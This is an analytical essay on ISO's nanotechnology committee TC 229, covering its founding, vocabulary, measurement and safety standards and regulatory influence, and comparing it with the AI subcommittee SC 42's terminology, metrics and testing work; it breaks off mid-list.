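# ISO's nanotechnology standards as a precedent for AI standards

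## The founding of ISO's nanotechnology committee and its first standards, 2005 to 2012

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private body in Geneva whose members are national standards institutes, about 160 of them by 2011. It publishes standards, which are documents agreed by consensus that set out definitions, methods, requirements or guidance. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In June 2005 ISO set up a technical committee, TC 229, to write standards for nanotechnology while the field was still young. In 2017 ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), did much the same for artificial intelligence by founding a subcommittee called SC 42. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) draws on TC 229 in its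 discussion of SC 42. How useful TC 229 is as a guide to SC 42 depends on what work it did and who did it.

Nanotechnology is the deliberate manipulation of matter at the nanoscale, about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At these sizes a material can behave quite differently than it does in bulk, and engineers exploit the difference. In *Building the Nano Standards Frontier* (2025), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists quantum dots in television screens, nanostructured catalysts and the fatty particles that carry gene therapies into cells. These products have little in common except size, which is awkward for a standards committee because it normally covers one kind of product or one trade.

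### From proposal to published standard

The request for an ISO standard usually comes from a manufacturer, which takes it to its national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States or the British Standards Institution (BSI). That body sends ISO a proposal with a scope and a justification. ISO founds a new technical committee if two-thirds of the national bodies that vote are in favour and at least five promise to work on it actively, according to Delemarle and Throne-Holst (2012), in *The Role of Standardisation in the Shaping of a Vision for Nanotechnology*. Both sat on national committees that mirrored TC 229, Delemarle in France and Throne-Holst in Norway. Countries join a committee as participating members, which take part in the work and vote on drafts, or as observers. Experts rather than ISO staff then draft the standards in working groups, each led by one country, mostly by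 email and telephone between meetings.

*Introduction* (Murashov and Howard, 2011), the opening chapter of a handbook on nanotechnology standards, describes two rounds of agreement. The interested parties in each country first settle a national position, and then the countries seek agreement with each other. Each country has one vote, whatever its size. ISO defines consensus as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned, so unanimity isn't required. In practice, according to the National Law Review, a standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

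This is a high bar for a field that changes every year, and ISO has two lesser kinds of document. A technical specification covers matters not yet settled and needs approval from two-thirds of the committee members who vote. ISO reviews it after three years and may confirm it for three more. After that, under the rules printed in ISO's *Nanotechnologies — Vocabulary* (2010), it must become a full International Standard or be withdrawn. A technical report is for information only.

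TC 229 relied heavily on technical specifications and technical reports. When it had published only two documents, Delemarle and Throne-Holst counted 22 specifications and eight reports among its projects, but three full standards. The committee's first chairman, Peter Hatto, defended this as worthwhile preparation for standards that nobody could write yet.

### Why ISO acted in 2005

One reason for founding the committee was the money going into nanotechnology. World spending on nanotechnology research and development passed an estimated $4 billion in 2004, according to *Update on ISO nanotechnology standards activities* by David Ensor, who represented an American technical society in the US group that advised on the committee's work. Governments and companies expected trade to follow, and buyers and sellers would need to agree on what terms meant.

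Countries had also begun to write standards on their own. China formed a working group on nanomaterials in December 2003 and published its first industry standards the next year. Britain set up a national committee in May 2004. ANSI convened a panel that August, at the request of the White House science office, and Japan started a study group in November. If they had all continued separately, exporters would have faced different definitions and test methods in each market. An ISO standard also has a legal advantage. Murashov and Howard point out that, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, exporters have no grounds to complain of a trade barrier when a country requires imports to meet an international standard.

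Murashov and Howard, who worked at the US government's institute for occupational safety, also saw a safety reason for standards, and cited genetically modified food as a warning. Companies had put it on the market without showing shoppers much benefit or being open about its safety, and the public's rejection set the technology back. They wanted nanotechnology standards to come early enough to guide the handling of risks before anybody was hurt. Their argument was as much about protecting the market as about protecting people. The committee's 2009 mission statement combined the same aims, calling for science-based standards that would promote commercial applications "in a secure manner".

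### London, November 2005

Britain had proposed the committee, and BSI provided its chairman and secretariat. BSI also hosted the first meeting in London on 9–11 November 2005, with support from the Department of Trade and Industry, according to an ISO notice carried by Times Higher Education, *Inaugural Meeting of ISO Technical Committee on Nanotechnologies* (2005). ANSI says 14 countries attended, while *ISO Tackles Nanotechnology* (2005), published the following month in the trade magazine Quality Digest, reports 22 delegations. The larger number is probably more accurate, since Delemarle and Throne-Holst list 23 countries as participating members at the start.

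The delegates agreed a scope that covered both the understanding and control of matter at the nanoscale and the use of its special properties in materials, devices and systems. The wording has lasted: ANSI gives the same scope today in ANSI's *U.S. TAG to ISO/TC 229, Nanotechnologies*. They also set up three working groups:

- terminology and nomenclature, under Canada;
- measurement and characterisation, under Japan;
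- health, safety and environment, under the United States.

A fourth group, on specifications for materials, followed in 2008 under China, which had already written national specifications and wanted international recognition for them. The group began with calcium carbonate and titanium dioxide, two powders with many industrial uses that come mostly from Asian producers. South Korea later led a fifth group, on products and applications. Large ISO committees normally split into subcommittees, but TC 229 chose to have none to keep its work coordinated.

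### Writing ahead of the technology

In its business plan, the committee described many of its future documents as "anticipatory" and "horizontal". An anticipatory standard is written before the products or practices it covers are established, and a horizontal standard serves many industries rather than a single application. For most earlier standards, a committee had chosen among solutions already in use. Delemarle and Throne-Holst mention Wi-Fi and Bluetooth as successful anticipatory standards. But TC 229 had to prepare for products that nobody could yet describe, whereas the engineers behind Wi-Fi and Bluetooth knew what their product was supposed to do.

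This largely explains why terminology and measurement came first. Both are useful whatever products eventually emerge. Scientists had also come to nanotechnology from different disciplines and industries and, as *Standardisation in Nanotechnology* (2019) notes, lacked common terms. Later documents depended on this work too, because a safety rule for nanoparticles is of little use if two laboratories disagree about what a nanoparticle is or get different sizes for the same powder. Thoreau (2011), in *One to Rule Them All*, noticed a small sign of this order in the committee's business plan, which described the terminology and measurement standards in the present tense and the safety and materials standards in the future tense.

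The committee chose its early projects in a less orderly way than its plan suggested. One delegate told Delemarle and Throne-Holst that the committee had suffered from "a fear of the white page" and needed to start on something. Countries voted for projects to which they could contribute no experts, partly in the hope that others would vote for theirs in return. Japan's electronics industry used carbon nanotubes, tiny rolled sheets of carbon, and the Japanese-led measurement group worked on almost nothing else until late 2009. The committee did not produce a roadmap for its work as a whole until the end of 2007. The strategy therefore explains which kinds of document came first, but their subjects depended a good deal on which countries offered drafts.

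### One document from start to finish

For example, the committee's first approved project began with a short British vocabulary for nanoparticles, PAS 71:2005, which BSI published on 25 May 2005, a few weeks before TC 229 existed. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", and the catalogue entry for BSI's *Vocabulary. Nanoparticles* (2005) classes it as a fast-track standard. The participating members approved Britain's proposal for an international document based on it, and the British led the drafting within the Canadian-run terminology group.

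ISO published the result in 2008 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 27687. The news service Science|Business, in *First international standards for nanotech have arrived*, called it the first concrete outcome of the committee's work. The specification set out three basic shapes according to how many of an object's outer dimensions fall within the nanoscale: three for a nanoparticle, two for a nanofibre and one for a nanoplate.

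BSI replaced the British text with a new edition in August 2011, and its record for that edition, *Nanoparticles. Vocabulary* (2011), shows that BSI withdrew it in March 2018. ISO meanwhile revised its own document under a new number, ISO/TS 80004-2, as one part of a larger vocabulary. In 2023 it merged that part and three others into a full International Standard, ISO 80004-1. The definitions of the shapes took about three years to go from a British pamphlet to an ISO technical specification, and another fifteen to reach a full standard.

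### What counts as a nanomaterial

ISO first published the core terms, the most important part of that vocabulary, in 2010 as the technical specification ISO/TS 80004-1. It defined the nanoscale as the "size range from approximately 1 nm to 100 nm". The current text, ISO's *Nanotechnologies* (2023), uses "length range approximately from 1 nm to 100 nm", with no change of substance. Both versions define a nanomaterial as a material that has at least one outer dimension in the nanoscale, or has internal or surface structure on that scale. The first group consists of separate pieces of matter, which ISO calls nano-objects. The second consists of nanostructured materials, such as a solid foam with nanoscale pores. A product that contains a nanomaterial is not necessarily a nanomaterial itself.

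The word "approximately" matters because neither limit is strict. The drafters set the lower limit to exclude single atoms and small molecules. Yet ISO accepts that people in the field treat graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as a nanomaterial, although it is thinner than a nanometre. As early as 2010, the drafters acknowledged that health and safety concerns do not stop abruptly at the upper limit of 100 nanometres.

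The vocabulary's stated purpose is to help laboratories and companies communicate, and imprecise boundaries do little harm there. They are a bigger problem for a regulator, who has to decide whether a particular powder falls under a rule. Real powders contain particles of many sizes, and the core definition does not specify what share of them must be small. European legislators had hoped to use an international definition. In their 2009 text on cosmetics, they undertook to adapt their own wording if countries agreed on one, but the EU later wrote its own legal definition.

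### Who was in the room

It mattered who wrote these documents if regulators and markets were going to rely on them. The scholar Ellen-Marie Forsberg, whose argument Thoreau summarises, judged the committee's legitimacy by three criteria. She asked whether a broad enough range of people took part (input) and whether the rules kept the work transparent throughout (procedure, or "throughput"), and she wanted some means of validating the finished standards (output). She concluded that the committee needed wider participation. Friends of the Earth Australia, an environmental group, had already raised concerns about the committee's first standards in a discussion paper of December 2008.

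Cost was a large part of the input problem. Kica and Bowman, using TC 229 as their example in 2012, argued that a "pay for play" system can shut out public bodies and civil society groups that cannot afford to take part, and Johnson and Bowman repeat the point. Travel added to the fees. The committee met about every six months, each time in a different country and usually on a different continent, although Ensor records two consecutive meetings in Asia in 2006, in Tokyo and then Seoul. This spread the burden of travel between regions, but an organisation that wanted to follow the work had to cross the world regularly. Even American government agencies, which could send staff to standards meetings, often had no budget for it.

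Thoreau added his own complaint that Europe had 15 participating members on the committee, while the Americas had five and Africa and the Middle East had few. He thought the cause was more likely a lack of resources than a lack of interest. He also objected that readers had to buy the standards. ISO/TS 27687 cost about 45 euros, and ISO (2009) priced an early report on workplace safety at 176 Swiss francs. The current 12-page core vocabulary sells for 41 euros. The complaint about price has applied much less to definitions since October 2009, when ISO opened a free public database of its terms. It still applies to test methods and safety guidance, which a worker or a small firm might want to read in full.

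ISO had answers to some of this. Every country had an equal vote, and consensus was meant to stop a bare majority from overriding a serious objection. Countries with a lower gross domestic product paid lower membership fees. Outside organisations could join as liaison bodies, which contribute to the work but don't vote. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was one, and ECOS, a European environmental group, became another in 2009. The committee promised in its business plan to take steps to attract members from Africa and the Middle East. It also created a task group on consumers and society, which first met in 2009 and discussed how to bring in missing groups.

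The attendance figures support only part of the criticism. Delemarle and Throne-Holst looked at three meetings in 2008 and 2009 and found 72 delegates who had attended all of them. Government laboratories or agencies employed 44 of them, companies 24, and universities three. The remaining category, which consisted mainly of consumer representatives, had one delegate. Industry therefore did not dominate by numbers, as it often does in standards work. Consumers were nearly absent, however, and lower fees for poorer countries could not fix this, because a consumer group in a rich country still had to pay for its own delegate. The public also had to wait until a text went to a vote to see it, because only members could see working drafts.

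Recruitment went better, with 32 participating members by June 2009 and 39 now, plus 18 observers. But Johnson and Bowman were still not satisfied in 2021, and wrote that a limited number of players did the drafting, many of them also influential in other international forums. Countries have equal votes, so a small country can help stop a draft, but it still needs experts to write one. By 2025 the United States alone had led the work on 29 of the committee's published documents, about a quarter of the total.

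## What the nanotechnology standards achieved in measurement, safety and regulation, 2008 to 2025

### The European definition of 2011

ISO's vocabulary did not specify what share of a powder's particles must be small for it to count as a nanomaterial, and European regulators needed a figure. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) therefore defined a nanomaterial as a material made up of particles, at least 50% of which, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nm. The definition covers natural, manufactured and accidentally produced particles.

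The Commission cited ISO's definition in its preamble and kept the size range but dropped the word "approximately". It left out solids that are nanoscale only in their internal structure, which ISO includes. A strict lower limit would have excluded graphene and the thinnest carbon nanotubes, so the Commission added them by name.

The main novelty was the 50% threshold. It was a convention, and the Commission acknowledged that there was no clear scientific basis for any particular value. Its scientific advisers had suggested a figure well below 1%, but the Commission thought this would cover too many ordinary materials.

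Nanoscale particles can make up most of a powder by number but very little of it by mass. If a powder contains 60 spheres 50 nm wide and 40 spheres 500 nm wide, all of equal density, then 60% of its particles are on the nanoscale, so it is a nanomaterial. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so each large sphere weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one. If a small sphere weighs one unit, the small spheres together weigh 60 units and the large ones 40,000, so the small ones make up about 0.15% of the mass.

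If an instrument misses half of the small spheres, perhaps because the large ones hide them, it counts 30 small spheres out of 70, or 43%, and the powder no longer qualifies as a nanomaterial. The missing spheres make up less than 0.1% of the powder's mass.

### Why laboratories disagreed

Real instruments easily made errors of this kind. Roebben, Rauscher and colleagues (2014) examined the problem for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *Towards a review of the EC Recommendation for a definition of the term "nanomaterial"*. Most commercial sizing instruments measured how much of the mass or volume lay in each size range instead of counting particles, and software converted the result into particle numbers. In the example above, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the measured mass is enough to change the material's classification.

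Particle shape also caused problems. Most techniques give the diameter of a sphere that would produce the same signal, but the EU definition of a nanomaterial depends on a particle's smallest dimension. A thin plate can therefore appear too large to meet the definition even when its thickness is within the limit.

Clumping was probably a worse problem, because the definition requires a laboratory to count every particle inside a clump, but most instruments treat the clump as one particle. Roebben and colleagues describe an interlaboratory comparison (a trial in which several laboratories measure the same sample by the same procedure) on a titanium dioxide powder called P25. The laboratories found an average diameter of around 200 nm, although the powder's individual particles are only about 19 to 37 nm wide. Anyone who relied on that average would classify a nanomaterial as an ordinary powder.

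Companies told the Joint Research Centre that whether a borderline raw material counted as a nanomaterial could depend on which test the supplier had chosen. Roebben and colleagues concluded that no single reliable method met all the definition's requirements. Only materials far from the threshold were easy to classify.

TC 229 had not filled this gap. The existing standards that Roebben and colleagues identified as highly relevant came from a different ISO group, the subcommittee on particle characterisation. TC 229 had started to consider a stepwise method for identifying nanomaterials, but it was unclear how the method related to the EU definition. The committee could not have written a separate method for every kind of powder, because no standards body has enough expert time to do so.

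### NanoDefine

The EU instead paid for a research project, NanoDefine, with 29 partners in 11 countries. It ran from 1 November 2013 to 31 October 2017, according to the project record kept by Sciensano, Belgium's public health institute (*Development of an integrated approach based on validated and standardised methods*). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates as 2011 to 2018.

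According to Faveri and colleagues, the partners assessed more than 40 measurement methods and wrote 23 standard procedures for preparing samples, measuring them and analysing the data. They worked with 15 industrial substances as well as consumer products, because a method that works on uniform beads may fail on a pigment.

The project recommended that laboratories start with a quick, cheap screening method. For difficult materials, they would then use a slower confirmatory method such as electron microscopy, which involves photographing the particles and measuring them individually. A software tool called the NanoDefiner helps the user choose a method and then classifies the result as nanomaterial, not a nanomaterial, or inconclusive.

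The partners also ran interlaboratory comparisons of eight methods. Some were fit for purpose and others still needed work, according to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Teams were able to prepare samples from sunscreen, toothpaste and a plastic, but not for the silica in a pancake mix. Faveri and colleagues call the project a "significant success" and report that laboratories across Europe and beyond have adopted its procedures. The project's own results are more modest, since NanoDefine gave laboratories a common way to choose a method and some methods that worked on suitable materials.

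NanoDefine also advised the Commission on how to revise the definition so that laboratories could apply it. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) lists the project's results among the work behind its technical guidance. Several of the changes make measurement easier, as the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) explains:

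- A laboratory counts the particles inside a clump only if it can identify them there.
- It may ignore particles more than 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) across in at least two directions.
- It can rule out a powder that has very little surface area for its volume.

The new text covers only solid particles, and it replaces the list of named carbon materials with a general rule for very thin rods and plates. It also fixes the threshold at 50%. The 2011 text had allowed a lower figure in special cases, but no EU law had used the option. Non-governmental organisations objected more strongly to the fixed threshold than to any other change.

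It is unclear how much NanoDefine contributed to this. The Joint Research Centre published its options for changing the definition in 2015, two years before the project ended, and the Commission attributes the main scientific reasons for the 2022 changes to that centre's reports. NanoDefine contributed more clearly to the measurement guidance.

### The committee's own measurement standards

TC 229 eventually standardized the most important confirmatory method, transmission electron microscopy, in ISO 21363, published in 2020. The standard explains how to measure the size and shape of particles, including how to prepare the sample, calibrate the microscope, take enough images for a sound statistical result and report the data.

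The committee had good evidence that the procedure worked. Eric Grulke of the University of Kentucky first led an interlaboratory comparison in the United States, in which government agencies and companies such as HP and DuPont measured gold reference particles. The proposal went to TC 229 in 2016. Laboratories in several countries then repeated the exercise on harder samples, including gold rods, titanium dioxide and carbon black, through VAMAS, an international network for testing measurement methods. The effort took nearly eight years, according to ANSI's *New Nanotechnology Standard Supports Product Quality during Manufacturing Processes* (2020). The standard arrived nine years after the definition that had made it urgent. A companion standard for scanning electron microscopes followed in 2021.

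How well laboratories agree still depends heavily on the sample. *Metrological Protocols for Reaching Reliable and SI-Traceable Size Results* notes that earlier comparisons almost all used round, uniform particles that separate easily. *Benchmarking the ACEnano Toolbox for Characterisation of Nanoparticle Size and Concentration* reports one such trial, in which results for gold particles ranged only from 58 to 65 nm.

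Commercial powders are harder to measure consistently. In *Particle size analysis of pristine food-grade titanium dioxide and E 171*, seven laboratories estimated what share of the particles in a white food colouring was smaller than 100 nm. The average estimate was about 26 to 30%, depending on the sample, with a relative standard deviation between laboratories of about 18%. These samples were far enough below the 50% threshold that the disagreement did not matter, but for a powder at the threshold, the same relative spread would be about nine percentage points either way.

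Laboratories also needed realistic powders of known particle size to check their measurements against. In June 2025, the Joint Research Centre announced two, one of titanium dioxide and one of barium sulfate (*Two certified reference materials for more reliable nanomaterial testing*).

### What the safety documents ask for

The committee's health and safety group started with working conditions. The technical report ISO/TR 12885 summarized what scientists knew about health effects, ways of assessing exposure and methods of control. It advised companies, researchers and workers on making, handling, using and disposing of manufactured nanomaterials, as Quality Digest's *New Nano Standards* (2009) reported.

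ISO/TR 13121, also a technical report, was published in 2011 and sets out a process for evaluating risk. A company describes the material and its intended uses, gathers evidence on hazard and exposure over the product's life, and assesses the risk. It then decides what to do, records its reasons, and reviews the decision when new evidence appears. Where data are missing, the company makes cautious assumptions and states them. Much of this process follows a framework that DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published in 2007.

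ISO/TS 13830, a technical specification from 2013, gives guidance to manufacturers that choose to label consumer products containing manufactured nano-objects. In the same year, an EU rule took effect requiring cosmetics makers to put the word "nano" in brackets after each nanomaterial ingredient, so labelling was not optional for those products in the EU.

### Control banding, step by step

ISO/TS 12901-2, the most practical of the safety documents, covers control banding. Employers normally measure how much of a substance workers breathe in and compare the result with a legal or recommended limit. Most nanomaterials had no such limit, and often there was no good measurement either. Control banding uses broad categories in place of the missing numbers. ISO (2014) presented it as usable even where knowledge of toxicity and exposure is "limited or lacking".

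1. The employer puts the material in a hazard band. The first edition had five, from A for the least harmful to E for the most. If the material already has a health classification under the international system for labelling chemicals, the employer starts from that. If not, the employer works from the ordinary form of the substance or from a similar material, and leans towards caution.
2. The employer then chooses an exposure band, which reflects how easily particles could get into the air. It depends on the process and on the form of the material. Particles fixed in a solid plastic are unlikely to escape, while a dry powder that workers pour from a bag escapes easily. Suspensions in liquid usually fall somewhere in between, unless somebody sprays them.
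3. A table combines the two bands into a control band, which gives the level of protection. The levels run from ordinary ventilation, through extraction at the source, to full enclosure and a specialist's advice.
4. The employer checks that the controls work and keeps records. If the required protection is impractical, the employer can change the process, for instance by buying the material as a paste, and go through the steps again.

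The same substance can therefore need only simple air extraction in one workshop but a sealed chamber in another. An employer with an existing plant can also use the method in reverse, starting from the controls already in place to see which tasks need attention first.

The method is weakest at its first step, because if the hazard band rests on a poor guess, the table will turn that guess into a precise-looking instruction. The method also covers only what workers inhale, according to the abstract of the second edition (ISO, 2026). ISO issued that edition in February 2026, twelve years after the first, and again as a technical specification, which suggests the committee still does not consider the subject settled.

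### Which regulators used the documents

EU lawmakers mostly relied on the Commission's definition. They put its main elements into the law on biocides in 2012, the law on medical devices in 2017 and the technical annexes of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, in 2018. The laws on cosmetics and novel foods kept their own definitions, according to the European Commission. None of these laws uses ISO's definition unchanged. Lawmakers have also been slow to adopt the Commission's 2022 revision. In June 2025 REACH still used the 2011 version, according to the Joint Research Centre.

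The US Environmental Protection Agency also wrote its own test. Its 2017 reporting rule for nanoscale materials exempts a substance if particles between 1 and 100 nm make up less than 1% of its weight. The powder of 100 spheres would be a nanomaterial in the EU but exempt from the American rule. ISO founded TC 229 partly to avoid this kind of mismatch.

The committee has influenced law indirectly. The Commission started from ISO's size range, and in 2022 it wrote that its core terms should build, where possible, on those of ISO and CEN, the European standards body. CEN also adopted ISO 21363 as a European standard, and national bodies such as Slovenia's SIST (2022) then published it. Regulators and laboratories took terms and methods from the committee, but regulators decided which materials to regulate.

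Workplace guidance gives a more favourable picture of ISO. In *Global nanotechnology regulatory governance from a network analysis perspective*, Snir and Ravid (2016) studied how policies on nanotechnology and occupational safety spread, treating each policy or guidance document as a point in a network and each citation as a link. An earlier conference version, *Global Nanotechnology Regulatory Governance* (Snir and Ravid, 2013), covered 128 documents from 92 organisations between 2000 and 2012, with 262 citations among them.

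About 70% of the network was tightly connected and about a quarter of it was isolated. A few documents received most of the citations. Snir and Ravid also gave each organisation an authority score, which is higher when the documents citing it also cite widely. In 2012 the US institute for occupational safety, NIOSH, had the highest score at 0.12, followed by ISO at 0.09 and BSI at 0.08. A partnership between a German government institute and the German chemical industry association was fourth. In 2007, when the network had far fewer organisations, NIOSH and ISO had tied at 0.22.

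Snir and Ravid concluded from this that private international standards bodies act as "centers of information" that spread national policies to other countries. This fits what is known of TC 229, where NIOSH staff were active in the American delegation and the United States led the safety group. American guidance therefore had a direct route into ISO documents.

Most of the documents in the study were in English and came from Europe, North America and Australia, with only a few from Asia. Snir and Ravid acknowledged that their data did not show whether any of the policies worked. For example, a citation of one guide in another does not show that a factory installed better ventilation.

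### Did the standards calm early fears?

Ajit Jilla, who chaired the American advisory group to TC 229 from 2016 to 2020, told ANSI that the committee had "played a crucial role in allaying many of the early concerns" about safety. ANSI, which administers the advisory group, published the remark to mark the committee's twentieth anniversary. Jilla gave no evidence for the claim, such as surveys of regulators or the public before and after the main documents appeared.

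Chemicals law is one rival explanation. The European Commission concluded in June 2008, when TC 229 had barely begun to publish, that existing legislation covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle, as it recalled in 2011. Since 2020, REACH has required companies to supply specific information about the nanoscale forms of their substances. Companies can ignore a technical report, but a regulator can refuse to accept a registration that lacks this information.

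Toxicology is another explanation. Early worries were about nanomaterials as a class, and research gradually replaced them with findings about particular materials. In 2014, for example, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify the others. The committee may also have contributed, because toxicologists need shared terms and reliable size measurements to compare their results. But NIOSH and BSI were issuing their own workplace guidance, so employers would have had something to follow even without ISO.

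The 2013 academic article *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance through "soft law" approaches* reviewed many kinds of non-binding programmes, not only ISO's, and judged their effects "inconsistent and limited to date".

The concerns also remain. The EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring in 2022, after its food safety authority could no longer rule out that it damages DNA. ANSES (2023), the French agency for health and safety in food, the environment and the workplace, called the Commission's revised definition of a nanomaterial too restrictive and warned that it could weaken public health protection.

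## The AI committee's work compared with the nanotechnology committee's, 2017 to 2026

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, resolved in 2017 to create SC 42, a subcommittee on artificial intelligence. This was three years before TC 229, the nanotechnology committee, published its electron microscopy standard. SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), and the parent organisations completed the ratification in May. One of the Beijing resolutions added societal concerns to the work programme, whereas TC 229's task group on consumers and society first met four years after TC 229 was founded.

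ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. The chairman, Wael William Diab, is also American, and ISO lists his term until the end of 2027. Heather Benko manages the committee for ANSI, which also names her as its contact for nanotechnology standards, so at least one person has worked on both.

### Who writes the AI standards

SC 42's job is to lead JTC 1's work on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Its remit is therefore horizontal, like TC 229's, but it shares much more of the drafting with other committees. It has five working groups of its own, on foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods, and six active joint groups on subjects such as health, finance, functional safety and software testing. SC 42 is linked to ISO's group on particle characterisation but not to TC 229.

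The AI committee is also larger. ISO counted 31 participating members in December 2020. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members and 26 observers, while the nanotechnology committee, TC 229, had 39 and 18. More than 800 experts contribute to the AI committee's work, and about 250 people attend each of its plenary meetings, half of them online. Twenty of TC 229's participating members attended its November 2025 plenary in Incheon, South Korea, five more than the year before, according to *Nanotechnology Newsletter, No.28* (2026) from the Japanese Mirror Committee for ISO/TC229.

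SC 42 says that developing countries make up a third of its members. Its liaison bodies include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. This is a broader group than TC 229 had in its early years, when consumers were nearly absent. But liaison bodies still cannot vote, and the list does not show how many of them send anyone to the drafting sessions.

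### Counting the documents

TC 229 started slowly and then sped up. It had 42 documents after ten years (ANSI, 2015), while SC 42 reached 40 in about eight years.

| Date | TC 229 | SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2011 | 11 | not yet founded |
| June 2015 | 42 | not yet founded |
| November 2021 | 95 | 9 |
| July to September 2025 | 114 | 40 |
| April to June 2026, reseller's count | 145 | 45 |

The last row comes from *ISO/TC 229* and *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* by iTeh Standards, a reseller that counts both committees' documents in the same way. Its figure for TC 229 is probably too high to compare with the earlier ones. The Japanese newsletter lists only seven TC 229 publications in the year to February 2026, three of them revisions, so the committee cannot have added 31 documents since July 2025. The reseller may be including old editions that ISO has replaced. That would affect the SC 42 count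 less, because SC 42 has had little time to replace anything. In mid-2026, ISO listed 43 published SC 42 documents and 49 in preparation.

SC 42 also had a head start because it took over JTC 1's work on big data in 2018. Five of the six documents it had published by the end of 2020 came from that work, and only one was about AI.

Counting documents gives a technical report on possible uses of AI the same weight as a standard that companies pay auditors to check compliance with. It also doesn't show whether anybody follows the documents. About half of SC 42's 43 documents are full International Standards, while TC 229 still publishes mostly technical specifications, including at least six of the seven documents in the Japanese list. This difference more likely arises because many SC 42 standards describe how an organisation should manage its work than because AI is the more settled field.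 Experts can agree on how to manage work without first agreeing on how to measure an AI system.

### Terminology

In 2022 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 22989, its counterpart to the nanotechnology vocabulary. It was a full International Standard from the start, whereas the core nanotechnology vocabulary was a technical specification for 13 years. In April 2023 the committee supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free of charge, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), which partly addresses Thoreau's complaint against TC 229 about price.

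ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that humans have set. Unlike the definition of the nanoscale, it contains no number, which makes it easier to agree on but harder to apply. For example, a spreadsheet that forecasts sales from last year's figures arguably fits it.

As with nanomaterials, European lawmakers defined AI using wording from outside ISO. The EU's AI Act follows the OECD's definition, as revised in 2023, under which a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit and the system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The change from "human-defined" objectives matters for systems that learn goals nobody wrote down.

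The vocabulary also aged quickly. It appeared a few months before ChatGPT introduced the general public to generative AI, which produces text or images. By mid-2026 an amendment on generative AI had completed its main round of voting but was still unpublished, and the committee had begun a second amendment. TC 229 is also revising its terms, including those for carbon nano-objects, but carbon nanotubes themselves have not changed since 2005.

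### Measuring a particle and measuring an AI system

A particle's width is a physical length, so it has a correct value, even when clumps and odd shapes make that value hard to find. A laboratory can trace its result to the metre through a chain of calibrations. If two laboratories agree on which dimension to measure and still get different widths for the same particle, at least one has made an error.

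Robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps performing well when conditions change, is not a quantity of this kind. One of SC 42's standards, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a neural network's behaviour. A typical property takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and a limit *ε* on how much somebody may alter it. The network is robust at *x* if it gives the same answer for every altered input *x′* whose distance from *x* is at most *ε*:

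f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The proof can be exact, but somebody first has to choose *ε*, the photographs and the measure of distance *d*. A network might withstand any small change in brightness but fail when the picture is tilted by five degrees. Two laboratories could therefore report different levels of robustness for the same network without either making a mistake. The problem is worse for a chatbot because there is no agreed measure of distance between two questions.

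Simpler quantities depend on the sample. SC 42's specification for classification tasks, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers measures such as accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. If 10 of 1,000 medical scans show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is 99% accurate, but its recall, the share of real tumours found, is 0%. A standard can define both formulas and require testers to report the make-up of the sample, but the accuracy figure will still change if the next hospital has a larger share of patients with tumours.

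A dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, is even harder to measure. Testers have to decide which tasks represent the danger, how much help to give the model and how long to keep trying. If they fail to get a dangerous answer, a more skilful team may still succeed, so their result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. No title on ISO's list of published and draft SC 42 documents mentions dangerous capabilities. The closest are a specification on controllability and drafts on red teaming (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) and on the risks of generative AI.

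This difference is easy to exaggerate. At the Incheon meeting, twenty years after TC 229 was founded, delegates were still voting on which techniques for measuring nano-objects to class as recognised and which as under development. A nanomaterial's toxicity, which is what people worry about, also depends on the dose, the animal and the test. A dangerous AI capability may be more like a particle's toxicity than its width.

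### Testing standards and joint tests

SC 42 and JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee are writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. The part already published, an overview, applies an existing set of software testing standards to AI. It covers how to plan tests according to risk, which parts of a system to test (including its data and model), and what to document. It does not set a pass mark or prevent a tester from choosing easy questions.

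More specific parts are further off. In mid-2026 the parts on red teaming and on the quality of text generators were at an early drafting stage. The 2025 business plan listed two topics as at least five years away, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models. One was a part on systems that keep learning after release, and the other was a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work).

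TC 229 usually has something firmer to build on. The Japanese newsletter describes one interlaboratory comparison after another:

- For a method of analysing carbon nanotubes by heating them, the drafters plan to print the results of a trial in an appendix.
- Laboratories have compared measurements of graphene by laser light, as part of the work to turn a technical specification into a full standard.
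- The Japanese researchers who led the revision of ISO 21362, on sorting particles by size in a flowing liquid, organised a large international trial of the method.

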